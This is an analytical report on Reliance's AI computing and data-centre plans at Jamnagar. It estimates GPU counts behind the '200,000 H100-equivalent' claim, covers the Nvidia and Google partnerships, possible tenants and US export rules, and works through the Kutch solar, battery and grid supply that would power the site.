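Nvidia sells the GB300 as a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, wired together so that they can work as one machine. Server makers rate the rack at roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts. At 140 kilowatts, one megawatt can power about 7.1 racks, or roughly 514 GPUs.

Some of the IT load goes to network switches, storage and other servers, and Reliance hasn't said whether its megawatts are IT load or total load. The table shows how much these two factors affect the estimated number of GPUs. The last column divides Reliance's H100-equivalents by that estimate.

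| Assumption | GPUs in 44 MW | GPUs in 120 MW | H100s per GB300 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the power goes to GPU racks | 22,600 | 61,700 | 3.2 to 3.3 |
| IT load, with a tenth for other equipment | 20,400 | 55,500 | 3.6 to 3.7 |
| Total load at a PUE of 1.3, with the same tenth | 15,700 | 42,700 | 4.7 to 4.8 |

The middle row is probably closest, because data-centre companies usually quote IT load. Reliance would then have about 20,000 GPUs in its first fleet and about 55,000 in the full 120 MW, and would be counting each GPU as equivalent to about 3.6 H100s.

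Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 200,000 H100s would need around 250 MW, not counting networking. By Reliance's count, GB300s do the same inference with less than half the power. That improvement took about two and a half years, so a delay isn't entirely bad for the later 120 MW. Nvidia planned to start shipping its next generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. If Reliance buys those chips instead, the same 120 MW could do more work than Reliance promised in June.

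### Why the inference figure flatters the total

The number of H100s that a newer chip can replace depends on the task. Based on Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 GPU compares with an H100 roughly as follows.

| Measure | GB300 GPU relative to an H100 |
|---|---|
| Calculation with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 2.5 times |
| Speed of reading from memory | 2.4 times |
| Amount of memory | 3.6 times |
| Calculation with 4-bit numbers, against the H100's 8-bit rate | 7.6 times |

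Inference benefits most from the newer chip. A model writes a reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the data to be read. A GB300 reads memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so with four-bit parameters it would read 4.8 times as many per second as an H100 using eight-bit ones. An H100 can also store parameters in four bits, which removes part of this advantage, but it has no circuits for four-bit calculations. The GB300's extra memory also lets it serve more users at once.

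Developers mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because training makes a great many tiny adjustments that coarse rounding can spoil. At those precisions, a GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. For training, the estimated 55,500 GPUs would equal about 139,000 H100s, not 200,000, and the initial fleet would equal about 51,000, not 75,000.

Reliance said it was counting "on an AI-inference basis", and its ratio is modest for chip marketing. Nvidia has advertised a gain of up to 30 times over the H100 when the GB300's predecessor runs very large models. If Reliance uses Jamnagar mainly for inference, a ratio of 3.6 is reasonable. The resulting figure of 200,000 is misleading when compared with another company's count of actual GPUs, or with Mukesh Ambani's February promise of computing for "training and large-scale inference".

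Reliance also told shareholders that this capacity would place it among the largest AI infrastructure platforms being built anywhere. That is an exaggeration for 120 MW, since American companies are building single sites of a gigawatt or more. The project would be very large for India, though. The government's subsidised pool of computing for start-ups and researchers had about 38,000 GPUs of various types in late 2025, many of them less powerful than a GB300.

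Even the 44 MW could serve a lot of people. A GPU could plausibly produce 2,000 tokens a second when running a medium-sized model for many simultaneous users. At that rate, 20,000 GPUs would produce about 3.5 trillion tokens a day, or more than 6,000 for each of Jio's 542 million customers. Most customers would use far less, but larger models and AI agents that work through long tasks would use up the capacity much faster. Demand therefore depends heavily on which services Reliance offers.

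### The Nvidia partnership and American export rules

Reliance and Nvidia announced their partnership in October 2024 at Nvidia's AI summit in Mumbai. Press reports said Nvidia would supply Blackwell processors for a 1 GW data centre that Reliance was building. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell family, so the initial fleet looks like the first part of that plan.

If the 44 MW is the fleet, it will open two and a half years after the announcement and provide less than a twentieth of a gigawatt. The companies have not published an order with a quantity, a price or delivery dates, and a partnership doesn't oblige Reliance to buy a gigawatt's worth of chips or Nvidia to reserve them.

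The American government can also affect the supply. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The basic limit for each country was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s over about three years, although companies could apply to import more. By Reliance's own count, its initial fleet alone would have exceeded India's limit. The rule compared chips using a different formula, but Reliance would almost certainly have needed special approval for the full 120 MW.

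The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, so Reliance could plan a large purchase without a national cap. A later administration, or the same one in a trade dispute, could impose another cap. The risk is greatest for chips Reliance has not yet received, which is a reason to buy early. But if the building isn't ready, 44 MW of processors bought for $880 million would lose about $15 million of value for every month in storage.

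### What "sovereign" means here

Reliance calls this project "sovereign", a word with no settled meaning in computing. According to Nvidia, Huang described sovereign AI at an event in Mumbai as nations using "their own data to drive innovation", and told the audience, "You should not export data to import intelligence". That definition suits Nvidia, because a country could meet it while buying all its processors from the company.

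Mukesh Ambani said in February that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence" (The Core, 2026). Most users of the Jamnagar GPUs would still be renting them, though from an Indian company. Reliance would control some parts of the system and depend on American companies for others.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | If the American supplier withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and daily operation | Reliance | Little would change |
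| Customers' data | Reliance and its customers, under Indian law | The data would stay in India |
| Open models, such as Meta's Llama | Meta develops them, and Reliance can run its own copy | Existing copies would still work, but new versions might not arrive |
| Closed models, such as Google's Gemini | Google | Google could end access |
| GPUs | Nvidia designs them, and they are made mostly in East Asia | Installed chips would keep running, without replacements or full support |

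The claim is strongest for data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows US authorities to demand data that American providers control, even if they store it abroad. An Indian bank that rents servers in India from an American cloud company may be exposed to such a demand. It would be much less exposed if it used machines that Reliance owns and runs, which could also matter to government departments.

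For models, the answer depends on the partner. Reliance told shareholders that its joint venture with Meta would offer "sovereign hosting within India", with models that customers could inspect and move elsewhere. That is realistic for an open model, because the operator holds a complete copy. Nvidia also gives away models and data for building AI in Indian languages. It says one collection contains 21 million artificial profiles of Indian people, created from public census data. Reliance could keep these models and data even if its relationship with Nvidia ended.

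Chips are the weakest part of the claim, because Reliance would have very little control over whether it can buy new ones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ambani Vows $110 Billion to Build AI Infrastructure in India* notes that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated in the United States and parts of East Asia. An export ban would not switch off the GPUs at Jamnagar, and Reliance would still have sovereignty over how India uses them. But they would start to look dated after about five years, and India has no comparable chip to replace them.

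### Who will use it, and who pays

Reliance says it wants to sell AI infrastructure and services to consumers, companies and governments. In the June speech, Reliance said it also planned to use the Jamnagar computing to run its own applications in Indian languages. It did not name any outside customer that had reserved part of the 44 MW or the 120 MW, so this capacity has no announced lease comparable to Meta's.

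Jio is the obvious first customer. Thakur said on the January call that Jio already provides a "sovereign cloud" called MeghRaj to the government and sells similar services to companies and banks. Reliance Intelligence would develop AI products to run on these services. The parent company or Reliance Intelligence would pay for the data centres and GPUs, and Jio would lease what it needed.

This arrangement shifts most of the risk of idle or obsolete chips from Jio Platforms, and the outside investors who bought its shares in October, to the parent company. Thakur also said that Jio was free to lease GPUs "from anybody else", so Reliance Intelligence can't count on even its sister company's business. Jio has already chosen Google's Gemini for its free AI offer to customers, and Thakur said that Jio earned money from the deal. The deal creates no demand for Reliance's own GPUs unless Google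 runs Gemini on them.

Demand matters even more because Ambani has promised to cut the cost of AI as dramatically as Jio cut the cost of mobile data. If the initial 20,400 GPUs cost $880 million and lasted five years, they would lose $176 million of value a year. If the GPUs were in use 70% of the time, customers would have to pay about $1.40 an hour for each one to cover that loss, before electricity, staff and the building. At 40% use, they would have to pay nearly $2.50.

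Low prices could attract enough customers to keep the GPUs busy, just as they filled Jio's mobile network. But Jio had years to fill that network, and much of the equipment, such as towers and buried fibre, stayed useful throughout. A GB300 that runs at half capacity until 2029 will by then be competing with chips at least one generation newer, and probably two.

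## The Google cloud region and other possible tenants

On 29 August 2025, Reliance announced that it would set up a cloud region at Jamnagar with Google Cloud, using Google's hardware and software. Reliance may therefore not have to buy every processor it sells time on there. The companies gave no size, cost or opening date, and neither appears to have given any of these details since.

### What the companies announced

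Reliance would design, build and power the site to Google Cloud's specifications, according to Indian Chemical News' *Reliance and Google expand partnership for India's AI growth*. Jio would provide the fibre to Mumbai and Delhi, where Google already has public cloud regions. Indian Startup News' *Ambani's Reliance expands partnership with Google Cloud* adds that Google would install its AI models, development tools and "AI hypercomputer", a combined system of processors, networking and software.

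Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the plan for the cloud region in a video message to Reliance's shareholders. Kanchwala (2025) reported in *AI Opportunity In India Is Extraordinary* that Google would build the region for Reliance, powered by clean energy from Reliance and connected through Jio. Punjab Kesari's *Reliance in collaboration with Google to transform AI adoption* (2025) also called it "dedicated to Reliance".

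A region dedicated to one company is unusual. Any business can open an account and use Google's regions in Mumbai and Delhi. At Jamnagar, Google's direct customer would be Reliance, which planned to use the region for its own businesses and to sell AI services from it to companies, start-ups, developers and public bodies. An Indian start-up could use Google's processors there, but probably as a customer of Reliance.

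### Who would run it, and on whose chips?

The accounts differ on who would operate the region. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Reliance Ties Up With Google, Meta to Expand AI Plans* reported that Google would work with Reliance to "design and operate" it, but Reliance's announcement seems to have covered only design, construction and power.

Who operates the region matters for Reliance's promise of "sovereign" computing, because US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to demand customers' data if Google ran it. In France, Google has dealt with this by having S3NS, a company controlled by the defence group Thales, run its cloud technology in French data centres. Reliance could play the same role at Jamnagar, but the companies haven't said that it will.

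Reliance and Google also haven't said which chips Google would install. Google rents out both Nvidia GPUs and its own AI processors, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (October 2025), the companies promised to give more Indian organisations access to TPUs. Reliance linked this to its plan for several gigawatts of clean-powered computing, but neither company mentioned Jamnagar or the cloud region. The TPUs could be installed at Jamnagar, or Reliance could sell time on TPUs in Google's other data centres.

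TPUs would make Reliance less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on American suppliers. Some customers would find them less convenient, because developers often have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on a TPU.

Google would probably own any TPUs at Jamnagar, since it has mostly kept them in its own data centres and rented them out. Google would then pay Reliance for the building and electricity, and Reliance would pay Google for computing. If the region were 50 MW, the processors would cost about $1 billion at the $20 million per megawatt used earlier, and would lose about $200 million of value a year. Google would bear that loss if Reliance paid only for what it used. But cloud companies often ask large customers to commit to a minimum spend, and a large enough commitment would leave Reliance with most of the risk even though Google owned the chips.

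### How it differs from Meta's building

Meta is leasing its building for its own apps and AI work, so it doesn't need Reliance to find customers for the computing capacity. The Google cloud region, however, would depend on how much computing Reliance used and sold.

Reliance would at least start with some demand of its own. Google Cloud was already its largest public cloud partner, according to Kanchwala, and the companies said the new region would support Reliance's work in energy, retail, telecoms and financial services. The group's online businesses are very large. Reliance told shareholders in June 2026 that its streaming service, JioHotstar, had recently reached 72.5 million simultaneous viewers. But running a video service or a shopping site takes far less power per user than a large AI model, so these businesses alone might fill only a small region.

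The region could also compete with Reliance's own GPUs. A company that wants Google's closed Gemini models would need Google's systems, so Reliance could sell that service without taking business from its own machines. But a developer running an open model, such as Meta's Llama, could use either. Reliance would then be offering Google's computing and its own to the same customer, and would have good reason to fill its own GPUs first because it had already paid for them.

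The word "region" gives little indication of how large Google's facility would be. Jamnagar already has a region for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which came out of a ten-year alliance that Microsoft and Jio announced in 2019. Jio agreed to build data centres and Microsoft to install Azure in them. The first two sites, in Gujarat and Maharashtra, had room for up to 7.5 MW of computing equipment, less than a twentieth of Meta's 168 MW. An AI-focused region should need much more power, but it could still be small compared with the Meta building.

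### No sign of construction in 2026

At the June 2026 annual meeting, Mukesh Ambani named Google, Meta and Nvidia as the partners of Reliance Intelligence and said the business was entering its "execution" phase. Akash Ambani then said the Google partnership had "deepened", citing the free Gemini offer for Jio customers, but he did not report any progress on the cloud region.

The 12-month spending plans that Reliance Industries gave analysts in October are a stronger reason for doubt. Srikanth listed only Reliance's own computing and the unnamed hyperscaler's building. Reliance is supposed to build the Google site, so the list should have included the region if it was under construction.

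Google could be that hyperscaler, but then Srikanth would have left out Meta's building. His remark that the hyperscaler would pay for the "GPU" also fits Meta slightly better than Google, which has its own TPUs. The Google region could instead occupy part of the 44 MW or the 120 MW, but Reliance has named only Nvidia processors for that capacity.

The most likely explanation is that Reliance does not expect to spend much on the Google region before late 2027. If construction began then and took two years, the time Reliance has allowed for Meta's building, the region would open around the end of 2029. This inference rests on one answer on a call, and a small region could be ready sooner, especially if Reliance put it in an existing building.

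### Google's larger project at Visakhapatnam

About six weeks after the Jamnagar announcement, Google committed to a much bigger project in Visakhapatnam, a port on India's east coast. Google Cloud's *Google Announces First AI Hub in India* (2025) describes a planned investment of about $15 billion in an AI hub between 2026 and 2030, Google's largest investment in the country. Its partners there are AdaniConneX, a data-centre joint venture of the Adani conglomerate, and Airtel, Jio's main competitor in telecoms.

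| | Jamnagar | Visakhapatnam |
|---|---|---|
| Google's stated investment | None | About $15 billion |
| Planned size | Not disclosed | Gigawatt-scale |
| Timing | Not disclosed | Investment from 2026 to 2030 |
| Indian partners | Reliance and Jio | AdaniConneX and Airtel |
| Main purpose | Reliance's businesses and customers | Google's own products and cloud customers |

At the costs used earlier ($7 million to $10 million per megawatt for the building and $20 million per megawatt for the processors), the $15 billion would pay for roughly 500 to 550 MW, so it probably would not cover a whole gigawatt. It might pay for more if AdaniConneX covers the buildings, but some of it will also go on cables and energy. Even half a gigawatt would be about three times the capacity of Meta's building at Jamnagar.

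Google doesn't need Jamnagar for its own growth in India, because its Visakhapatnam site can serve Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud customers, and Google plans to land new submarine cables there. That leaves Jamnagar with the demand that comes through Reliance, which might be large, but Reliance has to find it.

Google still has reasons to go ahead at Jamnagar. It invested $4.5 billion in Jio Platforms in 2020 for a 7.7% stake, and Jio gives it access to a huge number of customers. A second large site on the opposite coast could also keep services running if Visakhapatnam failed, although Mumbai or Delhi could provide some of that backup. Neither Google nor Reliance has cancelled the Jamnagar plan, but Google has set a budget and schedule for Visakhapatnam and not for Jamnagar.

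### Is there another tenant?

As of early December 2026, Meta is the only outside company with a confirmed lease on the campus. The other companies linked to Jamnagar have made much weaker commitments or are involved as vendors to Reliance.

| Company | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Contracted | A lease on a 168 MW data centre |
| Google | Announced | A cloud region for Reliance, without a size or date |
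| OpenAI | Reported to be in talks in 2025 | No agreement with Reliance on data-centre capacity |
| Nvidia | Supplier only | GPUs for Reliance's own computing |
| Microsoft | No confirmed lease on the AI campus | A small, older Azure region with Jio |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No confirmed link | No announced capacity at Jamnagar |

Reliance clearly wants more tenants. In their joint statement on the lease, reproduced in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), Reliance and Meta described Reliance as a single provider of everything a hyperscaler needs. Ambani added that Jamnagar would become "a landmark destination for hyperscale AI computing".

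OpenAI was the most widely reported candidate. In March 2025 the technology publication *The Information* reported that Reliance had discussed selling data-centre capacity to OpenAI and Meta, as summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI And Meta Seek AI Alliance With India's Reliance* (2025). According to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI, Meta in talks with Reliance for AI partnerships* (2025), the talks covered running both companies' models in the planned 3 GW centre at Jamnagar, which would let the companies keep local customers' data in India. Meta declined to comment, and Reliance and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

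The story was right about Meta's interest, since Meta signed a lease 15 months later. But the 2025 talks were about running AI models for Indian customers, a narrower use than Meta now plans.

Later in 2025, *The Economic Times* reported that OpenAI was also talking to several Indian data-centre companies. Outlook Business' *Stargate Project May Land in India as OpenAI Holds Talks* relayed that OpenAI wanted at least 1 GW in India for its Stargate data-centre programme and had been in separate discussions with Reliance for over six months. The Indian government had asked OpenAI to store Indians' data locally. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Weighs Indian Partners for Stargate* gave possible budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. At the building costs used above, $500 million would pay for 50 to 70 MW without processors, far short of 1 GW, so OpenAI was probably looking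 at a first phase or planning to rent.

In February 2026, OpenAI became the first customer of the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, part of another Indian conglomerate. The deal starts at 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW. OpenAI could still take space at Jamnagar, but it now has another way to reach the capacity it reportedly wanted.

OpenAI works with Reliance in streaming. JioHotstar uses ChatGPT to help viewers find programmes, and Reliance Industries said in October that engagement with the feature had grown 75% in a quarter. Reliance is the customer in that arrangement, which doesn't require OpenAI to use any computing at Jamnagar.

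Microsoft and Amazon also have other places to expand. Microsoft has built a large cloud region around Hyderabad, and Amazon has regions there and in Mumbai. In December 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India over four years, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its businesses. Neither named Jamnagar as a destination for that money. Reliance could still win some of their business if land or power ran short at their own sites, but it would probably first have to show that it can deliver Meta's building on time.

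## The electricity supply: Kutch solar, batteries and the grid

Reliance has promised to run its own AI computing at Jamnagar entirely on solar power from Kutch, and Meta describes its leased building as "powered by renewable energy". But on 30 October 2026, Reliance could not confirm that it had installed any panels in Kutch. It was making panels quickly at Jamnagar, expected its first transmission links in early 2027 and had not opened its battery factory. The first computers at Jamnagar will therefore probably get at least their night-time power from the national grid or the refinery's own power plant.

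### Panels and batteries made at Jamnagar

A solar panel begins as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Factories melt it into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, turn the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and wire the cells together into panels, also called modules. Reliance plans to do every step at Jamnagar and make the glass too. It started with the last two steps, so for now it presumably buys its wafers from other companies.

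Karan Suri, who answered for the energy business on Reliance Industries' October call, gave analysts the following picture.

| Product | State on 30 October 2026 | Next target |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Capacity above 6 GW a year | 20 GW a year in early 2027 |
| Solar cells | Capacity of nearly 5 GW a year | 20 GW a year in the first half of 2027 |
| Polysilicon, ingots, wafers and glass | In progress | No date given |
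| Battery packs and containers | Not yet commissioned | Up to 40 GWh a year, probably by mid-2027 |
| Battery cells | Not yet commissioned | 35 to 40 GWh a year, late in 2027 |

The date for battery packs is uncertain because Suri said only that they would come in the "next half year". When an analyst asked whether he meant by June, Suri replied that Reliance would start ramping up cells between June and December. He probably meant packs in the first half of 2027 and cells in the second. Until it makes its own cells, Reliance would have to buy them for its packs, most likely from China, which dominates the industry.

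In June the first phase of the battery factory was still due in 2026, so the date has slipped again. Reliance also said in June that its new energy business would contribute meaningfully to results from FY27, but by October Srikanth expected earnings to start in FY28.

The panels use heterojunction cells, which add very thin layers of a second form of silicon to an ordinary silicon wafer. Their main advantage in Kutch is that they lose less output in the heat. A conventional panel might lose about 0.3% of its power for each degree above 25°C, or 10.5% at 60°C, which a panel can easily reach on a summer afternoon. Reliance claims 15% better temperature performance, which would reduce the loss to about 9%. It also claims around 2% more energy overall, a useful gain but too small to change how much land or storage the project needs.

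The batteries will use lithium iron phosphate, which is cheaper and more durable than the nickel-based chemistries in many electric cars. It stores less energy per kilogram, but weight hardly matters for stationary batteries. Reliance has committed to expanding the factory to 120 GWh a year, three times its first-phase capacity.

### The size and state of the Kutch project

Anant Ambani described the Kutch project to shareholders in June, according to Business Today's *Reliance AGM 2026* (2026). The site covers 550,000 acres, or about 2,200 square kilometres, and combines solar panels with batteries to provide power day and night. Reliance expects the completed project to generate more than 40 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

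Reliance called this about 3% of India's annual electricity requirement. It is closer to 2.5% of the 1,600 TWh that Mukesh Ambani gave for India's generation in 2023, and demand has grown since. At the August 2025 meeting, Reliance said the site could meet nearly 10% of India's needs within a decade. The two figures may refer to different stages, but the June figure is the more cautious one for planning.

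Forty TWh a year is an average of about 4.6 GW. Solar panels produce nothing at night and less than their maximum for most of the day, so the project would need about 18 GW of panels, assuming a capacity factor (average output as a share of maximum output) of 25%. At five acres per megawatt, the panels would occupy roughly 90,000 acres, about a sixth of the site, so land is unlikely to limit the project.

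At the peak of construction, Reliance aims to install 55 MW of panels and 150 megawatt-hours (MWh) of batteries a day. At that rate, 18 GW of panels would take 11 months. But 55 MW a day is 20 GW a year, the entire planned output of the panel factory. The factory's current capacity of about 6 GW a year would support only 16 MW a day. The battery target is even more demanding, because 150 MWh a day is 55 GWh a year, more than the first phase of the battery factory could make.

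In October Sanjay Mookim of J.P. Morgan asked whether Reliance had started installing panels after the monsoon, as planned. Suri said the work was on track but added, "I will not say that the first module has gone". He said project development had picked up pace and Reliance would have enough panels in place for the first transmission connections in the first quarter of 2027. That target is plausible for a first block of panels, which would be far smaller than 18 GW.

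The data centres will also have to share Kutch's electricity with the rest of the group. The table compares the main uses with the planned 40 TWh. It assumes that the computers run at full load all year. It also applies a PUE of 1.3, except to the 3 GW campus, where 3 GW is the total load.

| Possible use | Electricity a year | Share of planned Kutch output |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance's 44 MW | 0.5 TWh | 1% |
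| Reliance's 120 MW | 1.4 TWh | 3% |
| Meta's 168 MW | 1.9 TWh | 5% |
| The refinery, at a steady 1,450 MW | 12.7 TWh | 32% |
| A 3 GW data-centre campus | 26.3 TWh | 66% |
| 3 million tonnes of hydrogen | 150 TWh | 375% |

The Central Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Order in Petition 161/MP/2024* (2025) gives the refinery's load, as stated by Reliance. The hydrogen figure is based on an assumed 50 MWh of electricity per tonne of hydrogen made by splitting water. Reliance wants, within ten years, the capacity to make chemicals equivalent to 3 million tonnes of green hydrogen. It has signed a $3 billion contract to supply green ammonia, which is made from hydrogen, to Samsung C&T, a South Korean trading and construction company.

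On these figures, Kutch could easily supply the data centres that have dates or contracts, but not the hydrogen programme at its full planned size as well. To supply both in full, Reliance would have to build much more solar capacity or buy power from others. Otherwise it would have to choose which customers to serve first. A data centre would probably outbid a hydrogen plant, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing and a large part of the cost of hydrogen.

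### A worked example for Meta's building

Reliance has not published a power plan for Meta's 168 MW building. The following calculation gives an idea of the scale. It assumes that 168 MW is the IT load, that the computers run at full power all year and that the PUE is 1.3. It also assumes that the solar farm has a capacity factor of 25% and that the batteries cover 15 hours a day, including the early morning and evening, when the sun is too low to meet the load.

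| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computers' electricity use | 168 MW × 8,760 hours | 1.47 TWh a year |
| Whole site's electricity use | 1.47 TWh × 1.3 | 1.91 TWh a year |
| Site's average load | 168 MW × 1.3 | 218 MW |
| Solar capacity | 218 MW ÷ 0.25 | About 870 MW |
| Storage for 15 hours | 218 MW × 15 hours | About 3.3 GWh |

The building therefore needs solar capacity of about four times its average load. If the batteries return 88% of the electricity that goes into them, the solar farm has to grow to about 950 MW to make up for the losses. The batteries would need to be nearer 3.7 GWh, because they lose some energy as they discharge and operators avoid draining them completely.

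Panel supply should not delay the project, because the Jamnagar factory could make 950 MW in about two months at its October capacity and Meta's building does not open until 2028. Batteries are more likely to cause a delay. A 40 GWh-a-year factory would make 3.7 GWh in about five weeks, but only once it was running at full capacity, and Reliance also needs batteries for its other customers.

At illustrative prices of $500,000 per megawatt of solar and $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage, 950 MW of solar and 3.7 GWh of storage would cost about $845 million, excluding the transmission line. That is large compared with the $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion estimated earlier for the building. To recover 10% of the $845 million each year, Reliance would have to charge Meta about $44 per megawatt-hour, before transmission and maintenance. The $50 used in the previous sections is therefore reasonable,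 though perhaps a little low.

Solar output would also fall below its yearly average during the monsoon, when clouds might reduce the capacity factor to 18%. The 950 MW solar farm would then produce about 72% of what the building and its batteries needed, and batteries designed to last one night could not store electricity from May for use in July. Reliance could install about 1,300 MW of panels, but many of them would produce unwanted power in the sunny months. A few dark days in a row would be worse, because at half its normal output the 950 MW farm would fall short by about 2.8 GWh a day. The shortfall over three such days would be more than twice the batteries' capacity.

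Reliance's installation targets suggest that it does not intend to power the data centres overnight with batteries alone. At peak, it plans to install 55 MW of panels and 150 MWh of storage a day. At that ratio, a 950 MW solar farm would have about 2.6 GWh of storage, enough for 12 hours of Meta's load before losses, which would fall a few hours short on an ordinary night. The finished project may have a different mix, since these are peak rates. Reliance could also give the data centres more than their share of the batteries and run the hydrogen plants mostly by day.

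Some of the assumptions may be too high. Data centres rarely run at full power all year, and if 168 MW is the total load, all the results fall by nearly a quarter. Desalinating seawater for cooling, however, would add a little to the load. In all these cases, the data centre would still need several hundred megawatts of solar and at least a couple of gigawatt-hours of storage.

### The line from Kutch and the national grid

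Reliance Industries told shareholders in June that it was building a dedicated transmission corridor from Kutch to Jamnagar and had awarded the construction contracts. The corridor is further along than most of the electricity plan. Reliance gave no capacity or completion date for the whole corridor, and the early-2027 "connectivity" Suri mentioned may refer only to its first stage or to a connection with the national grid.

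The capacity the transmission line needs depends partly on where Reliance puts the batteries. If they were at Jamnagar, the line would have to carry nearly all of the midday solar output. For Meta's supply, that could mean more than 900 MW at noon and nothing at midnight. Batteries in Kutch could smooth the output before it entered the line, which would then carry a steady 218 MW or so. Anant Ambani described solar and storage in Kutch as a single integrated system, which suggests that Reliance has chosen the smaller, cheaper line.

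Jamnagar already has a connection to the national grid. The state-owned Power Grid Corporation built a 400-kilovolt line between the refinery and a substation at Jam Khambhaliya for ₹328 crore (about $39 million), according to Rediff Money's *Powergrid Commissions Jam Khambhaliya Transmission Project in Gujarat* (2024). The line was built for the refinery, not for AI. It would help the refinery meet its renewable purchase obligation (RPO), an Indian rule that requires large electricity users to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources, Sharma reported in *PGCIL commissions project that'll allow Reliance's Jamnagar oil refinery to meet its RPO*.

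In the case before the regulator, Reliance said it had the right to draw 500 MW from the grid from October 2024 and another 300 MW from March 2026. At a PUE of 1.3, the 44 MW, the 120 MW and Meta's 168 MW would use about 430 MW, so the 800 MW would cover them if the refinery continued to rely mostly on its own plant. A full gigawatt of computers would need 1,300 MW, which exceeds both Reliance's grid rights and what the local network could originally handle. T&D India's *Reliance Industries among qualified entities for Jamnagar transmission scheme* (2024) explained that voltage became unstable when the line linking Jam Khambhaliya with the wider grid carried more than 1,200 MW.

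India is fixing that with a much larger scheme, which will allow users around Jamnagar to draw about 3.6 GW. It includes a new substation and a 170-kilometre, 765-kilovolt line from Halvad, at an estimated cost of ₹3,815 crore (about $450 million). Bidding for the scheme began in January 2024, seven months before Ambani announced the data-centre campus, so the planners may have been thinking mainly of factories, the refinery and hydrogen, even though 3.6 GW is close to the 3 GW reported for the campus.

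The Central Electricity Regulatory Commission lists 14 October 2026 as the due date for these works. The refinery's own line is a rough guide to how late they could be. Power Grid originally expected to finish that line in September 2023 and declared it commissioned in May 2024, but the government's National Power Portal (2025) lists it as complete only in January 2025. According to the portal, engineers had energised the line in April 2024 to deter thieves, which they can do before it carries power to anyone. A similar delay of 8 to 16 months would move the larger scheme to between June 2027 and February 2028, still before Meta's building is due.

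Reliance was also developing a smaller renewable project at Jam Jodhpur, about 50 kilometres from the refinery, according to the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Order in Petition No. 132/MP/2024 along with IA.No.95/2024* (2025). The first phase was 254.5 MW of wind and solar, and a possible second phase would add 1,000 MW. Wind complements solar because it can blow at night and is usually strong in western India during the monsoon. But Reliance told the regulator it would use the first phase mainly for the refinery, and the grid operator warned that the planned 220-kilovolt lines could not carry the output of both phases.

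### Sending one's own power over the grid

Under Indian law, a captive generator may build its own line or send its power over the public grid. It also avoids the cross-subsidy surcharge, which large customers normally pay if they stop buying from the local distribution company. The surcharge helps keep electricity cheap for farmers and poor households. At an illustrative rate of ₹1.50 a unit, the surcharge on Meta's 1.91 TWh would be about $30 million a year.

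A plant has long qualified as captive only if its users own at least 26% of it and consume at least 51% of its output each year. CMS INDUSLAW (2026), an Indian law firm, reported amendments to the captive-plant rules in February and March 2026, a few months before Meta signed its lease. Reliance can easily meet the basic test with a refinery as large as Jamnagar's, but if Meta or its subsidiary were the legal consumer, it would be using electricity from a plant it did not own. Reliance would have a stronger case if it bought the electricity as the building's operator and passed on the cost, as the lease seems to provide.

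If the Kutch power travels over the interstate grid, its price will depend partly on when the solar project opens. India exempted solar projects that opened by June 2025 from interstate transmission charges and has been withdrawing the exemption in steps for later projects. Users pay half the charges if a project opens between July 2026 and June 2027, three-quarters if it opens in the following year, and the full amount if it opens after June 2028. A private line would avoid these charges, but Reliance would have to pay for the line.

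The rules on surplus power matter even more for a solar project. Under a system called banking, a customer can send unused electricity to the local distribution company and take back a similar amount later. National rules limit how much a customer can bank and cancel any credit left at the end of the month, so a surplus in May cannot cover a shortage in July. States set the details. Gujarat's 2021 solar policy, since replaced, charged large customers ₹1.50 a unit and let them use their solar credits only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on the same day, so the credits could not have covered a data centre's demand at night.

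The refinery connects directly to the interstate grid, not through the distribution company, so banking isn't available. Users of the interstate grid tell its operator in advance how much power they will send or draw in each 15-minute period, and they pay for deviations from the schedule. Reliance could sell its midday surplus on a power exchange and buy electricity in the evening, but it would be selling while other solar farms were also producing and buying when prices were high. It therefore has a good reason to use batteries even without its green promise.

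Reliance has already had difficulty sharing one grid connection among several businesses. It wanted to send surplus power from Jam Jodhpur through the same line that brings electricity to the refinery. The grid authorities agreed that this would make better use of the line but said the rules did not provide for a generator and a consumer sharing one. Reliance offered to submit one combined schedule and take responsibility for all the charges. Gujarat's state power company asked the regulator to make Reliance disclose where its 800 MW of grid power would come from.

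A second case before the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission is closer to the data centres' position. Reliance's solar-manufacturing subsidiary had its own right to 50 MW from March 2028 but needed electricity from October 2024, so the parent company asked to share its own connection with the subsidiary. The rules allow a parent and a subsidiary to share in some circumstances, but the Central Transmission Utility, which manages access to the interstate grid, argued that the rules did not cover rights converted from an older scheme. Reliance Intelligence is also a subsidiary and could face the same question if it became the legal consumer. Meta is not part of the group, which is another reason for Reliance Industries to remain the buyer of the building's electricity.

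### What will run the computers at night?

Reliance's 44 MW of AI computing is due at about the time Kutch gets its first transmission connection, so Kutch may supply some daytime power from the beginning. It is unlikely to supply power at night unless Reliance buys batteries from someone else, because the battery-pack factory may not open until the middle of the year.

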